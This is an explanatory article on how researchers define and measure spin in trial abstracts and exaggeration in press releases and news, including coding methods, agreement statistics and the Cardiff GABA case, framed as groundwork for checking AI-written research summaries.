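# Spin and exaggeration in abstracts and press releases, and what the research teaches about auditing AI-generated research summaries

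## What spin and exaggeration are, and how a finding reaches its readers

Spin is reporting that makes a result look more favourable than the study's data support. Exaggeration is a claim in a later text, such as a press release or news story, that goes further than the original paper's claim. Since about 2010, researchers, most of them in medicine and psychology, have measured both by comparing abstracts, press releases and news stories with the data or papers they came from.

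Research summaries written by large language models (LLMs) now need the same checking. An LLM is an AI system trained on a very large body of writing to continue whatever text it receives. When given a paper and asked to explain it to a patient in three sentences, it can overstate the finding much as a press release can.

### From the laboratory to the newspaper

A finding usually passes through several texts before it reaches the public. Researchers first report it in a paper, which opens with an abstract, a summary of a few hundred words. Many readers stop at the abstract, and in some parts of the world it may be the only part of a trial report that health professionals can easily get (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012, *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*). The university or the journal may then issue a press release for journalists.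 Researchers and press officers draft most university releases together, and the researchers approve the text before it goes out (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014, *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*). Journalists work from the release, the paper or both.

A small brain study from Cardiff University followed this whole path in the summer of 2011. In *Dorsolateral Prefrontal γ-Aminobutyric Acid in Men Predicts Individual Differences in Rash Impulsivity*, Boy, Evans and colleagues (2011) measured the concentration of GABA, a chemical that inhibits nerve cells, in a region at the front of the brain in two groups of healthy men, 12 in one and 13 in the other. They compared the measurements with each man's score for "urgency", the tendency to act rashly when distressed or craving something. In both groups, men with more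 GABA tended to have lower urgency scores. In the last sentence of the abstract, the researchers went much further and wrote that the findings clarify how GABA relates to "a wide range of psychiatric disorders".

Cardiff's press release, which survives as Medical Xpress' *GABA link to impulsive males* (2011), opens by suggesting that low GABA could be why some men are impulsive, act aggressively, drink and take drugs. Further down, it reports the narrower finding of a link between GABA and one aspect of impulsivity in male undergraduates with no history of psychiatric disorder or substance dependence. Boy also attributes behaviour to a complex interaction of genetic, social and environmental factors. A journalist who read to the end would have had most of the information needed for an accurate story.

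The news stories differed widely. BBC News' *Cardiff University on brain chemistry and aggression* reports that aggressive and impulsive behaviour "could be linked" to a lack of GABA, and in it Boy warns readers not to over-emphasise the link. The story also says the scientists recorded brain activity while the men made hypothetical decisions, which does not match the method in the abstract. This is an inaccuracy, but it is neither spin nor exaggeration because it does not make the finding sound stronger.

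The Daily Mail's version appeared on 9 August, during a week of riots in English cities, under the headline "Rioters have lower levels of brain chemical that keeps impulsive behaviour under control". The researchers had not scanned any rioters. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, later reprinted the headline as an example of staggering inaccuracy. The Sun told its readers that the team was developing a nasal spray against alcohol-fuelled violence. Three of the Cardiff scientists described the episode in January 2012 in evidence to the Leveson Inquiry, a public inquiry into the British press. Chambers, Sumner and Boy report in *How can we ensure a future of quality science reporting* that they complained to the Press Complaints Commission, then the newspaper industry's regulator, and won against the Daily Mail, the Sun and the Press Association news agency.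 It is less clear which text the reporters had worked from, and the dates alone do not settle it, because Medical Xpress posted its copy of the release on 11 August, two days after the Mail's headline.

An AI summary can enter this path at almost any point. It can replace the abstract when a reader gives an LLM the full paper and asks for the main points. A press officer can have an LLM draft the release, and a news site can have one write the story. A summary can also add a step at the end, when someone pastes a news story into a chatbot and asks for the gist. An LLM that received only the opening of the Cardiff release could faithfully repeat the line about drink and drugs. Anyone judging an AI summary therefore has to find out which text the model worked from.

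### Study designs and statistics

The GABA study was observational, meaning that the researchers measured what was already there without assigning anything to anyone. Such studies support causal claims less well, and Sumner and colleagues explain why using a correlation between drinking wine and having some disease. The same correlation could appear if wine raises the risk of the disease, if the disease leads people to drink more wine, or if some other factor that goes along with drinking wine is the real source of the risk.

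A randomized trial assigns treatments by chance. Suppose researchers randomly assign 100 people with migraine to take a new tablet and another 100 to take a placebo. Because the groups were formed at random, a difference between them at the end is due to either the tablet or luck. Before the trial starts, the researchers name a primary outcome, the one result they designed the trial to test. Here it is whether a patient's migraine days fall by at least half within three months. This happens for 40 patients in the tablet group and 32 in the placebo group.

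The difference of 8 percentage points in this trial has a P value of about 0.24, which means that if the tablet did nothing, chance would still produce a difference at least this large in roughly one such trial in four. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically nonsignificant when P is 0.05 or more, as it is here. They calculate a 95% confidence interval by a method that would produce a range containing the true value in 95% of repeated trials. Here the interval runs from about −5 to +21 percentage points, so the tablet may do slight harm, nothing, or a lot of good. It would therefore overstate the result to write either that the tablet works or that the trial proved it no better than a placebo.

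Researchers often express such comparisons as an odds ratio. The odds of improving are 40 to 60 with the tablet and 32 to 68 with the placebo, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.42. The ratio of the proportions, 40% and 32%, is only 1.25. Boutron and Ravaud (2018), in *Misrepresentation and distortion of research in biomedical literature*, warn that readers easily misinterpret odds ratios when the outcome is common. This warning also applies to the Cardiff group's research on exaggeration, which reports its main results as odds ratios.

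Whether a sentence overstates a result is a matter of judgement, so researchers usually have two people classify the same texts independently and then report how far they agree. The simple percentage of agreement flatters the coders, because two people who labelled texts at random would agree some of the time. The statistic kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

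If two coders agree on 85 of 100 abstracts and chance alone would give 50, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.70. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when the fault is rare. If two coders each find spin in 5 of 100 abstracts, but never in the same ones, they agree on the other 90, yet their kappa is slightly below zero.

### Two definitions and two reference texts

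The study of spin in trial reports began with a group of methodologists from Paris and Oxford. In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, Boutron, Dutton and colleagues (2010) defined spin as "specific reporting strategies, whatever their motive," that highlight a benefit of the experimental treatment although the primary outcome was nonsignificant, or that distract the reader from nonsignificant results. Suppose the migraine patients on the tablet also slept better, and the abstract ends, "The tablet is an effective option for patients with migraine." That conclusion is spin because it claims a benefit that the primary outcome did not show. If the abstract dwells on sleep, the reader may also miss the migraine result.

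The definition covers only trials with a nonsignificant primary outcome, and researchers soon stretched it. Yavchitz and colleagues, from the Paris side of the group, adapted it to randomized trials in general and looked for spin in press releases and news stories as well as in abstracts. By 2017 the word had several meanings. Chiu, Grundy and Bero (2017), in *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, collected 35 studies of the subject and sorted their definitions into four kinds:

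- reporting that distorts the interpretation of results and suggests a more favourable one (20 studies)
- a mismatch between the results and a more favourable interpretation of them (9)
- causal claims that the study design does not support (3)
- overinterpretation or inappropriate extrapolation (3)

Researchers applied the definition about causal claims only to observational and other non-randomized studies, where wording such as "X increases Y" is stronger than the design supports.

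Definitions of spin still differ. Yavchitz and colleagues count inappropriate extrapolation as a type of spin. *Statistical Gems and Cautions From the Statistical Advisory Board* (2025), by the statistical advisers of the journal Clinical Oral Implants Research, distinguishes spin, which distorts the interpretation of results within the study, from extrapolation, which extends findings beyond the people or outcomes studied. Extending a conclusion to more people, conditions or times than the study covered is also called overgeneralization. Under all these definitions, however, the coder asks whether the study's design and results support the claim.

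The Cardiff group used a different standard, judging press releases and news stories against the journal articles. The group, which included the three scientists who had complained about the riot stories, wanted to know where overstatement enters between the paper and the news. Sumner and colleagues note that earlier researchers had rated press releases for exaggeration without comparing them with the journal articles. They give no one-line definition of exaggeration, but they counted a release or news story as exaggerated when its advice to readers, its causal claims or its conclusions about humans from animal research went beyond those in the paper.

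They knew the paper was an imperfect baseline and remarked that many papers "already contain exaggeration". They used it anyway because they were not experts in every discipline they sampled, and because experts disagree among themselves. Comparing the strength of two statements requires much less specialist knowledge than deciding whether either is justified.

So a text that faithfully reports a spun paper contains spin but no exaggeration. The table applies both checks to three sentences that a person or an LLM might write about the invented migraine trial.

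| Sentence in the summary | Checked against the trial's results | Checked against the paper's claims |
|---|---|---|
| The tablet is an effective option for patients with migraine. | Spin | No exaggeration |
| The tablet prevents migraine, and patients should ask for it. | Spin | Exaggeration |
| The trial did not show that the tablet works better than a placebo. | No spin | No exaggeration |

The last sentence departs from the abstract but is the most accurate of the three. The opposite combination, exaggeration without spin, is also possible. If a paper's claims are overcautious, a press release can make a stronger claim that the data do support. Sumner and colleagues acknowledge this but think it is uncommon, because they assume that pressure to publish already leads most researchers to make the strongest claims their data can justify.

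Real texts are harder to classify. The opening of the GABA release looks like exaggeration when compared with the abstract, because it mentions aggression, drinking and drug-taking, none of which appears among the abstract's results. Its causal wording is harder to judge. "Could lie in" is stronger than "correlates", but Boy and colleagues themselves wrote that their findings "help account for" differences in self-control, which is close to a causal claim. The Cardiff coders also searched each paper's discussion section, and a sentence about drinking there could change the judgement that the release exaggerates. Even the abstract's remark about psychiatric disorders goes beyond the data, which came from 25 healthy men, at least for those who count extrapolation as spin.

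The choice of reference text may also affect how well coders agree. Yavchitz and colleagues report a mean kappa of 0.56 for spin, and Sumner and colleagues report 0.88 across their coding. Comparing two statements is probably easier than comparing a statement with a set of statistical results. But the groups also used different samples and written rules, so the gap may have other causes.

### Why the definitions leave out intent

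In everyday speech, spin is deliberate and brings to mind press secretaries and public relations. Chiu and colleagues describe this common meaning as a biased presentation "intended" to make an audience see matters favourably. The research definitions don't require intent. Boutron and colleagues include the phrase "whatever their motive", Yavchitz and colleagues write "intentional or unintentional", and *Statistical Gems and Cautions From the Statistical Advisory Board* said much the same in 2025.

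A coder has only the article to work from, and Boutron and Ravaud consider it almost impossible to tell whether a given case of spin comes from a poor grasp of research methods, copying what others in the field write, unconscious bias or a wish to mislead. A reader who takes the migraine tablet on the strength of the abstract is equally misinformed whatever the cause. The Press Complaints Commission treated the riot stories similarly. One outlet defended its version as a "genuine attempt" to make the research accessible and topical, but the Commission still found a breach of the accuracy clause in its code.

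Leaving out intent also makes the definitions usable for software. An auditor can check whether a trial's results support a summary without settling the contested question of whether an LLM can have motives. But a verdict of spin doesn't show where the overstatement came from. The model may have added it or copied it from the abstract. To find out which, an auditor has to check the summary against the paper's claims as well as its results.

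## Counting spin in abstracts

To measure how common spin is, researchers have to judge the wording of each abstract and classify it as containing spin or not. Many use a procedure that Boutron and colleagues devised for their 2010 study, *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, which also supplied the field's best-known definition of spin.

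### From trial report to verdict

Boutron's group chose trials with a nonsignificant primary outcome, because a claim of benefit is easiest to check when the main result does not support one. They searched MEDLINE, a database of medical papers, for randomized trials published in December 2006. Of the 616 reports they went through, only 72 compared separate groups of patients side by side and had a clearly identified, nonsignificant primary outcome. Khan, Lateef and colleagues (2019), in *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, applied the method to heart trials in six leading journals. They also left out trials designed to show that two treatments are equivalent, since a claim of equivalence may be justified in such a trial.

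Next the coders have to find the primary outcome, which authors do not always label. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry*, first looked for an outcome labelled primary in the paper. If there was none, they took the one used to calculate how many patients the trial needed, then the one in the trial's public registration, then the main objective. They dropped the trial if they could not identify a primary outcome from any of these.

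Two coders then read the abstract independently and compare its title, results and conclusions with the primary outcome. They look for a handful of recurring strategies:

- Authors dwell on some other result that was significant, such as a secondary outcome, a subgroup of patients, or improvement from start to finish within one group.
- Authors treat a nonsignificant difference as evidence that two treatments work equally well, or that a treatment is safe.
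- Authors stress the benefit of the treatment, with or without admitting that the primary outcome was nonsignificant.

Improvement within one group is weak evidence because many patients get better over time whatever they take.

The coders grade any spin they find in the conclusions. Khan and colleagues rated it high when the authors did not acknowledge the nonsignificant outcome, express any uncertainty, or recommend further trials. They rated it moderate if the authors expressed some uncertainty or recommended further trials, and low if the authors acknowledged the nonsignificant outcome. The coders settle disagreements by discussion, and a third researcher decides if that fails.

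Boutron and colleagues found spin in the abstract's conclusions in 42 of the 72 reports, or 58% (95% confidence interval 46% to 70%). In 17 of these, the conclusions dealt only with how well the treatment worked. Spin was less common in the abstract's results section (27 reports, 38%) and in the title (13, 18%). It also appeared in the main text, in 29% of results sections, 43% of discussions and 50% of conclusions.

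### A breast cancer abstract, coded

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) prints a real abstract of this kind, with the drugs renamed "treatment A" and "comparator B". Osborne and colleagues published the abstract in 2002. They had randomly assigned one of the two drugs to each of 400 postmenopausal women whose advanced breast cancer had progressed on earlier hormone treatment.

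The primary outcome was the time until the cancer progressed. The hazard ratio was 0.92, which means that the cancer progressed on treatment A at 92% of its rate on comparator B. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.74 to 1.14 (P = .43), so treatment A might slow progression by about a quarter, make no difference, or speed it up by 14%.

A coder would mark several passages. In the results section, the authors write that treatment A was "as effective as" comparator B on the primary outcome, which claims equivalence from a nonsignificant difference. They then report a secondary outcome, how long the tumours of responding patients stayed under control, with medians of 19.0 and 10.8 months. Only 17.5% of the women in each group responded, or about 35 per group. Randomization also no longer protects this comparison, because which women were included depended partly on the drug they received.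 However, the authors add an analysis of all patients, in which the difference in duration of response was significant.

The conclusion describes treatment A as "at least as effective", with efficacy results "slightly favoring" it. This repeats the claim of equivalence and also emphasizes a benefit, although the response rates were identical and only the duration of response differed significantly. The conclusion ends by calling treatment A an additional treatment option, which some coders would mark as an unsupported recommendation and others would accept as a modest remark. Its spin would count as high because it doesn't acknowledge the nonsignificant primary outcome, express uncertainty or call for further trials.

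A hazard ratio this close to 1 doesn't by itself establish that two treatments are equivalent. Researchers must decide in advance how large a difference they would still consider unimportant, and the whole confidence interval must fall within that margin. With a margin of 25%, the interval would have to lie between 0.80 (1 divided by 1.25) and 1.25, but this one starts at 0.74. The weaker claim "at least as effective" depends only on the upper end of the interval, which is 1.14, so the trial would support it with a margin of 25% but not with one of 10%. The abstract doesn't state a margin, so readers can't check the claim. The P value of .43 doesn't help, because a small trial of two very different drugs could easily produce the same value.

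Researchers wrote the neutral version for an experiment on how readers respond to spin. They replaced "as effective as" with "not more effective than" in both places and cut the 19.0 and 10.8 month figures, along with the references to slight favouring and an additional option. They kept the favourable, significant result for duration of response and added two results missing from the original: the time until treatment failed, which did not differ significantly (hazard ratio 0.96, interval 0.77 to 1.19), and the deaths, 35.4% on treatment A and 33.5% on comparator B. But the new conclusion, that treatment A "was not more effective", slightly overstates the case against the treatment, since the trial only failed to show a benefit.

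### Three families of spin

In *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies*, Lazarus, Haneef and colleagues (2015) listed more spin strategies than Boutron had and sorted them into three categories. Misleading reporting omits or embellishes information the reader needs, inadequate interpretation draws too much from the results, and inadequate extrapolation applies them beyond what the researchers studied. Two coders checked 128 abstracts on treatments, from 25 journals, against the list. They found at least one kind of spin in 107 (84%) and a high level of spin in the conclusions of 61 (48%).

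| Family | Strategy | Abstracts (of 128) |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading reporting | Omitting or neglecting harms | 34 (27%) |
| Misleading reporting | Promotional wording, such as "excellent results" | 33 (26%) |
| Misleading reporting | Selective reporting of outcomes | 15 (12%) |
| Inadequate interpretation | Causal language | 68 (53%) |
| Inadequate interpretation | Claiming safety from a nonsignificant difference | 15 (12%) |
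| Inadequate interpretation | Claiming equivalence from a nonsignificant difference | 13 (10%) |
| Inadequate interpretation | Claiming an effect from a nonsignificant difference | 7 (5%) |
| Inadequate extrapolation | Unsupported recommendations for practice | 25 (20%) |
| Inadequate extrapolation | Extending results to other patients, treatments or outcomes | 11 (9%) |

Causal language is the most common fault in the table, and the coders defined it broadly. They counted words such as "effective" and "improve", as well as a statement that a treatment "could shorten" an operation. They accepted statements that patients improved after treatment, and they exempted studies that used certain statistical methods meant to make up for the lack of randomization. Some of the cases are glaring, such as one team's claim, based on seven patients, that a drug increases oxygen in the brain after a haemorrhage.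 Others are ordinary medical prose. If causal language were not counted, the share of abstracts with spin would be between 30% and 84%, depending on how many of the 68 abstracts with causal language also had another fault.

Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *A new classification of spin in systematic reviews and meta-analyses*, classified spin in systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the studies on a question. They listed 39 types, 21 of which can occur in an abstract. Their three families are nearly the same as those of Lazarus and colleagues, except that they put unsupported recommendations for practice under interpretation instead of extrapolation.

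They also ran an online survey in which 122 members of Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews, sorted the 21 types by severity on a scale from −3 (less severe) to +3 (more severe). Unsupported recommendations for practice ranked as the most severe, with a mean of 1.83, followed by misleading titles (1.43) and selective emphasis on favourable efficacy results (0.75). Claiming equivalence from a nonsignificant result with a wide confidence interval, the main fault of the breast cancer abstract, ranked only twelfth, at −0.19. Stressing a relative effect when the absolute effect is small ranked last.

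The top of this ranking is fairly secure, but the order in the middle is uncertain. The types ranked ninth to fourteenth are within 0.17 points of one another, while the raters' scores for each had a standard deviation of at least 1.28. Only 26% of those invited took part, and they judged descriptions of spin, not actual abstracts. Yavchitz and colleagues point out that a misleading remark about a drug's effect on the heart could do far more damage than the same kind of remark about nausea.

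Later researchers have nevertheless treated the top nine types as severe. The means on either side of that cut-off are −0.12 and −0.16. By that list, the claim of equivalence in the breast cancer abstract would not be severe, but the remark about an additional treatment option would be if the coder took it as an unsupported recommendation.

The amount of spin reported depends heavily on whether coders count all types or only the severe ones. *Spin and Methodological Quality of Systematic Reviews and Meta‐Analyses* (2026), on root canal treatment, reports some spin in 12 of 13 abstracts but a high level in only three. In *The presence of spin in systematic reviews focused on diabetic neuropathy* (2022), coders looked only for the nine severe types, and none of the top six occurred in more than 4.4% of abstracts.

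### Why the rates differ so much

Of the 35 reports Chiu and colleagues reviewed, 31 measured how common spin was. In the abstracts of trials, the rates ranged from 9.7% to 83.6%, with a median of 56.8%. Rates in later counts have been as high as 97%.

Much of this spread disappears when coders apply similar rules to similar trials. Four groups followed Boutron's definition and coded only trials with a nonsignificant primary outcome. Khan and colleagues found spin in 57% of 93 cardiology abstracts. *Evaluation of spin in abstracts of papers in psychiatry and psychology journals* (Jellison, Roberts and colleagues) reported it in 56% of 116, and *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts of Allergy and Immunology* (Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues, 2025) in 53% of 66. Guo and colleagues found a higher rate in children's dentistry, 78% of 51.

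| Part of the abstract | Boutron and colleagues, all fields | Khan and colleagues, cardiology | Jellison and colleagues, psychiatry | Hamdan and colleagues, allergy | Guo and colleagues, children's dentistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 18% | 11% | 2% | 17% | – |
| Results | 38% | 41% | 21% | 44% | 45% |
| Conclusions | 58% | 48% | 49% | 45% | 76% |

Four of the five rates for conclusions fall between 45% and 58%, a spread that chance could produce in samples of this size. Severity varied more. Chiu and colleagues calculated that across eight earlier counts, 30% of such abstracts had a high level of spin in their conclusions, but only 5% did in the cardiology sample. Most of the cardiology researchers who spun a result either acknowledged that the primary outcome was nonsignificant or hedged their claims.

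The measured rate of spin depends heavily on which trials are included. In *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, Singstock, Abdul Khader and colleagues (2026) coded trials of treatments for a blood cancer whatever their results, and found spin in 25 of 71 reports (35%). Spin appeared in 14 of the 22 trials with a nonsignificant primary outcome (64%) and 9 of the 46 with a significant one (20%). The same people applied the same codebook throughout, so the difference does not come from the coding. If they had included only trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes, as Boutron did, they would have reported a rate nearly twice as high. It is therefore wrong to cite the 58% from 2010, which applies to 72 reports out of 616, as the share of all trial abstracts that contain spin.

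In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study reporting 'spin' in abstracts*, David Curtis of University College London raised a related objection to the psychiatry count. He argued that leading journals do not publish most negative trials, so the ones they do publish are an unrepresentative sample. That is a good reason not to extend the 56% to psychiatry as a whole, but which way the sample is skewed is less clear. Spin may have helped some of these papers get in, but editors at leading journals may also have removed more of it than editors elsewhere would.

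Codebooks account for most of the very high rates of spin. *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* (Tier, Verveer and colleagues, 2026) applied a seven-item checklist to 160 abstracts. One item was failing to mention adverse events, and 90% of the abstracts had that fault. Without that item, the rate would have been no lower than 81%, because 81% of the abstracts had two or more faults. Another rule may have raised the rate more. When a trial named no primary outcome, as happened in more than a quarter of the sample, the coders treated every outcome as primary, so any nonsignificant result missing from the abstract could count as spin.

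*Spin reporting is common in pilot and feasibility trials* (2026) found spin in 88% of 147 papers on hip and knee replacement. Pilot trials test whether a larger trial is practicable, but the most common fault, in 82% of the papers, was to emphasise how well the treatment worked instead. Fewer papers (27%) presented nonsignificant or unfeasible results as a success, a fault much closer to what Boutron's group counted.

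*Spin and reporting quality in systematic reviews of nonrandomized studies* (Galdino-Santos, Elagami and colleagues, 2026) found spin in the abstracts of 24 of 26 dental reviews. One of the two most frequent faults was failing to declare conflicts of interest. That is a real omission, but it doesn't necessarily lead readers to overrate the treatment.

### How subjective is the coding?

Researchers who count spin readily admit that the coding is subjective. Lazarus and colleagues add that an abstract can contain a sentence with spin and still be balanced overall, which can't be recorded with a yes-or-no rating.

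Agreement between coders is moderate to good. Khan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.73 for the abstract's conclusions, 0.64 for its results and 0.65 for the title, and Hamdan and colleagues report 0.67 for their coding of spin. If both coders in Khan's cardiology study found spin in about half of the conclusions, a kappa of 0.73 means that they disagreed on roughly 13 in every 100. The reported rate of 48% would have been about 41% if all of those disagreements had been settled as no spin, and about 55% if all had been settled as spin. The confidence interval for that kappa runs from 0.41 to 0.87, and at the lower end the rate could have been anywhere between 33% and 63%. That margin is wide for a single study, but far too small to explain a range from 10% to 97%.

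Replacing judgement with a number can reduce disagreement between coders. Galdino-Santos and colleagues trained their coders on five reviews outside the sample. They also defined a confidence interval for an odds ratio or risk ratio as "wide" if its ends lie more than 1.0 apart. Two coders who apply this rule will nearly always agree, but they may both be wrong. The interval in the breast cancer trial is only 0.40 wide, so the rule would not count it as wide, although it is compatible with both a useful benefit and some harm.

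The rule also conflicts with the classification it was meant to make more precise. Yavchitz and colleagues illustrate false claims of safety with a review that called albumin, a blood protein given to seriously ill patients, a safe treatment. They describe the confidence intervals for the risk of death as wide, but the main one runs from 0.95 to 1.28, which is narrow by this rule. The result can also depend on which treatment is the numerator of the ratio. An interval from 0.4 to 1.3 is narrow, but inverting the ratio gives an interval from 0.77 to 2.5, which is wide.

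Even high agreement shows only that two people read a codebook the same way. In Chiu and colleagues' review, researchers had written their own coding instrument for 23 reports, but had piloted it or tested its reliability for only 11 of them. Coders can also bring expectations to a paper, for instance if they know that a drug company paid for the trial. Researchers hid the author, funder or journal from coders in only two of the 34 reports that assessed published articles.

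## Comparing press releases and news with the papers behind them

To find out where the spin in a news story came from, researchers have to code the paper, the press release and the story for spin and compare all three. *Interpretation of Results of Studies Evaluating an Intervention Highlighted in Google Health News* (Haneef, Lazarus and colleagues, 2015) found spin in 114 of 130 news stories (88%) about the effects of treatments. One headline was "Vitamin D boosts strength of children", although the scientists had only found an association between mothers' vitamin D in late pregnancy and their children's muscle strength at age four. Haneef's team coded only the stories for spin, so they could not tell whether it came from the journalists or from the scientific articles.

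### How the Cardiff group coded three texts

Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared press releases and news stories with the papers behind them. They collected the 462 press releases about published, health-related research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. They matched each release with its paper and searched the national press, the BBC's website and Reuters for stories that appeared within 30 days. They found 668 stories, between none and ten per release. Coding one set of texts took three to four hours.

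The coders looked for advice to change behaviour, causal claims from observational studies, and conclusions about humans from research on animals, cells or simulations. They graded advice at four levels:

- no advice
- implicit advice, such as a remark that eating chocolate might be beneficial
- explicit advice to someone other than the reader, such as what doctors should tell patients
- explicit advice to the reader or the general public, such as what expectant mothers should do

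Each text's rating was the highest level of advice it contained. In one case, the release said that dairy farming would have to adapt if certain weather patterns continued, which is implicit advice, while a newspaper told readers to "spend 9p extra a pint and save Daisy the Dairy Cow".

For causal claims the coders used a seven-point scale, which the Cardiff group illustrated with wine and cancer.

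| Level | Kind of statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No statement about a relationship | – |
| 1 | Statement that there is no relationship | Wording such as "no difference" |
| 2 | Correlational | Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates |
| 3 | Ambiguous | Drinking wine linked to cancer risk |
| 4 | Conditional causal | Drinking wine might increase cancer risk |
| 5 | Can cause | Drinking wine can increase cancer risk |
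| 6 | Unconditionally causal | Drinking wine increases cancer risk |

In releases and stories, the coders graded only the title and the first two sentences, because press officers and journalists nearly always put the main claim first. In papers, they searched the whole abstract and discussion and took the strongest statement. They therefore counted a release as exaggerated only if its opening went beyond the strongest claim in either part of the paper. One team, for example, reported "significant associations" between antidepressants and severe adverse outcomes in older people with depression (level 2), and the release began, "New antidepressants increase risks for elderly" (level 6). The coders recorded caveats separately, so a careful explanation further down the release would not have changed its rating.

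For research on animals or cells, the coders noted whether the opening was explicitly about humans, implicitly about humans, or explicitly about something else. For example, "New drug found for Alzheimer's" is implicitly about humans if the drug was tested in mice. They then checked whether the scientists had made any such statement about humans in the paper's abstract or discussion.

A second person independently coded 27% of the releases and papers and 21% of the stories. The two coders agreed in 91% of cases. Kappa averaged 0.88 and ranged from 0.84 for causal claims to 0.93 for animal findings.

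The analysis also had to allow for several stories about the same release, because ten journalists who copy one exaggerated sentence do not supply ten independent pieces of evidence. The researchers used generalised estimating equations, which estimate how similar the stories about one release are and weight them accordingly. Ten identical stories would together count as one, with the total rising to ten if the stories were unrelated.

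### What they found

Between a third and two fifths of the press releases claimed more than the paper did, and news stories based on those releases were much more likely to exaggerate than stories based on the other releases.

| | Advice | Causal claims | Animal and cell findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases that exaggerated (95% interval) | 40% (33 to 46) | 33% (26 to 40) | 36% (28 to 46) |
| Stories that exaggerated when the release did | 58% | 81% | 86% |
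| Stories that exaggerated when the release did not | 17% | 18% | 9.6% |
| Ratio of the two rates for stories | 3.4 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 6.5 (3.5 to 12) | 20 (7.6 to 51) | 56 (15 to 211) |

The odds ratios are easy to misread. When a release exaggerated a causal claim, the odds that a news story did so were 81 to 19, or 4.26. When the release did not, they were 18 to 82, or 0.22. Dividing the first by the second gives about 19.4, close to the published 19.7, which the researchers calculated from the unrounded data. The odds were about 20 times as high, but the rate was only 4.5 times as high (81% compared with 18%), so saying that an exaggerated release makes exaggerated news "20 times more likely" would overstate the result.

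Sumner and colleagues conclude in their summary box that most exaggeration in the news was already present in press releases. According to their supplement, 75% of the stories that made a stronger causal claim than the paper followed a release that had also gone beyond the paper. But 52% of these stories also went beyond the release, either because the release had not exaggerated or because the journalist exaggerated further. Journalists went beyond the release less often in the other two categories, in 30% of the stories with exaggerated advice and 25% of those with exaggerated conclusions about humans.

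### Why an earlier study traced spin to the abstract

In 2012, Yavchitz and colleagues had linked spin in press releases to spin in the papers' own abstracts. They took 70 press releases about randomized trials from EurekAlert, an online database of science press releases, and looked for spin in each release and in the conclusions of the paper's abstract. They found it in 47% of the releases and 40% of the abstracts. When the abstract had spin, 26 of 28 releases had it too (93%), compared with 7 of 42 (17%) when the abstract had none. In an analysis that also included journal type and trial size, spin in the abstract was the only factor associated with spin in the release.

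A news story was also found for 41 of the trials. Twenty-one of these stories had spin, and 17 of those 21 covered a trial whose abstract also had spin.

Yavchitz's team also checked whether the releases could mislead readers. Separate pairs of assessors read either the full paper or the release and judged whether patients should get the treatment. Those who read the papers considered 54% of the treatments beneficial, compared with 79% for those who read the releases. The release readers overrated the treatment in 48% of the releases with spin and 8% of those without.

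The two studies seem to disagree about who is responsible for overstatement, and much of that disagreement comes from the standard each used to identify it. Yavchitz's team looked for spin, which an abstract can itself contain. Sumner's group counted only claims that went beyond the paper, so it could not trace an overstatement further back than the press release.

Using the paper as the baseline also creates a ceiling. In the Cardiff sample, 64 of the 214 observational papers already made an unconditional causal claim, the highest level on the scale, so no release about them could be scored as exaggerated. The 33% exaggeration rate comes from the 182 releases that the coders could compare with their papers. Excluding the papers at the ceiling would raise it to between 44% and 51%, depending on how many of the 64 were among the 182.

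Yavchitz's team also studied randomized trials, while the Cardiff group's causal analysis covered only observational research. Within each paper, Yavchitz's team looked for spin only in the abstract's conclusions, so the seven releases whose spin did not appear there may have taken it from elsewhere in the paper.

A more recent comparison suggests that spin also passes from abstracts into infographics. Many journals now publish these visual abstracts, which present a trial's main results in a few images and phrases. *Do infographics 'spin' the findings of health and medical research?* (Muller, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) examined 119 trials with a nonsignificant primary outcome from leading journals and found spin in 39 infographics (33%), 31 abstracts (26%) and 31 full texts (26%). The difference between infographics and abstracts was not significant (odds ratio 1.4, interval 0.8 to 2.4).

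Spin in the results was more common in infographics (26%) than in abstracts (14%), with an odds ratio of 2.1 (confidence interval 1.1 to 4.1). Designers often showed different values for the two groups without mentioning that the difference was not statistically significant. Spin in the conclusions was no more common in infographics than in abstracts, but 37 of the infographics had no conclusion.

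Muller and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 65 between spin in the abstract and spin in the infographic. Together with the totals, this implies that 28 of the 31 trials with a spun abstract had a spun infographic (90%), compared with 11 of the other 88 (13%). These percentages are close to the 93% and 17% that Yavchitz's team found for press releases. Eleven trials therefore had spin only in the infographic, and three had it only in the abstract. A test that pairs each trial's abstract with its infographic gives a P value of about 0.06, so the evidence that infographics add spin of their own is a little stronger than the published comparison suggests.

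### Which findings held up

The Cardiff group repeated the comparison on two new samples. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) covers 534 releases from the Lancet, the BMJ, Science, Nature and four other Nature journals. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) covers 348 releases from the same 20 universities as the original study, issued in the first halves of 2014 and 2015. This time two people coded every text. The results for causal claims were much the same in all three samples.

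| Sample | Releases with exaggerated causal claims | Stories that exaggerated when the release did | Stories that exaggerated when the release did not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Journals, 2011 | 21% | 80% | 26% | 11 |
| Universities, 2014 and 2015 | 27% | 82% | 16% | 24 |

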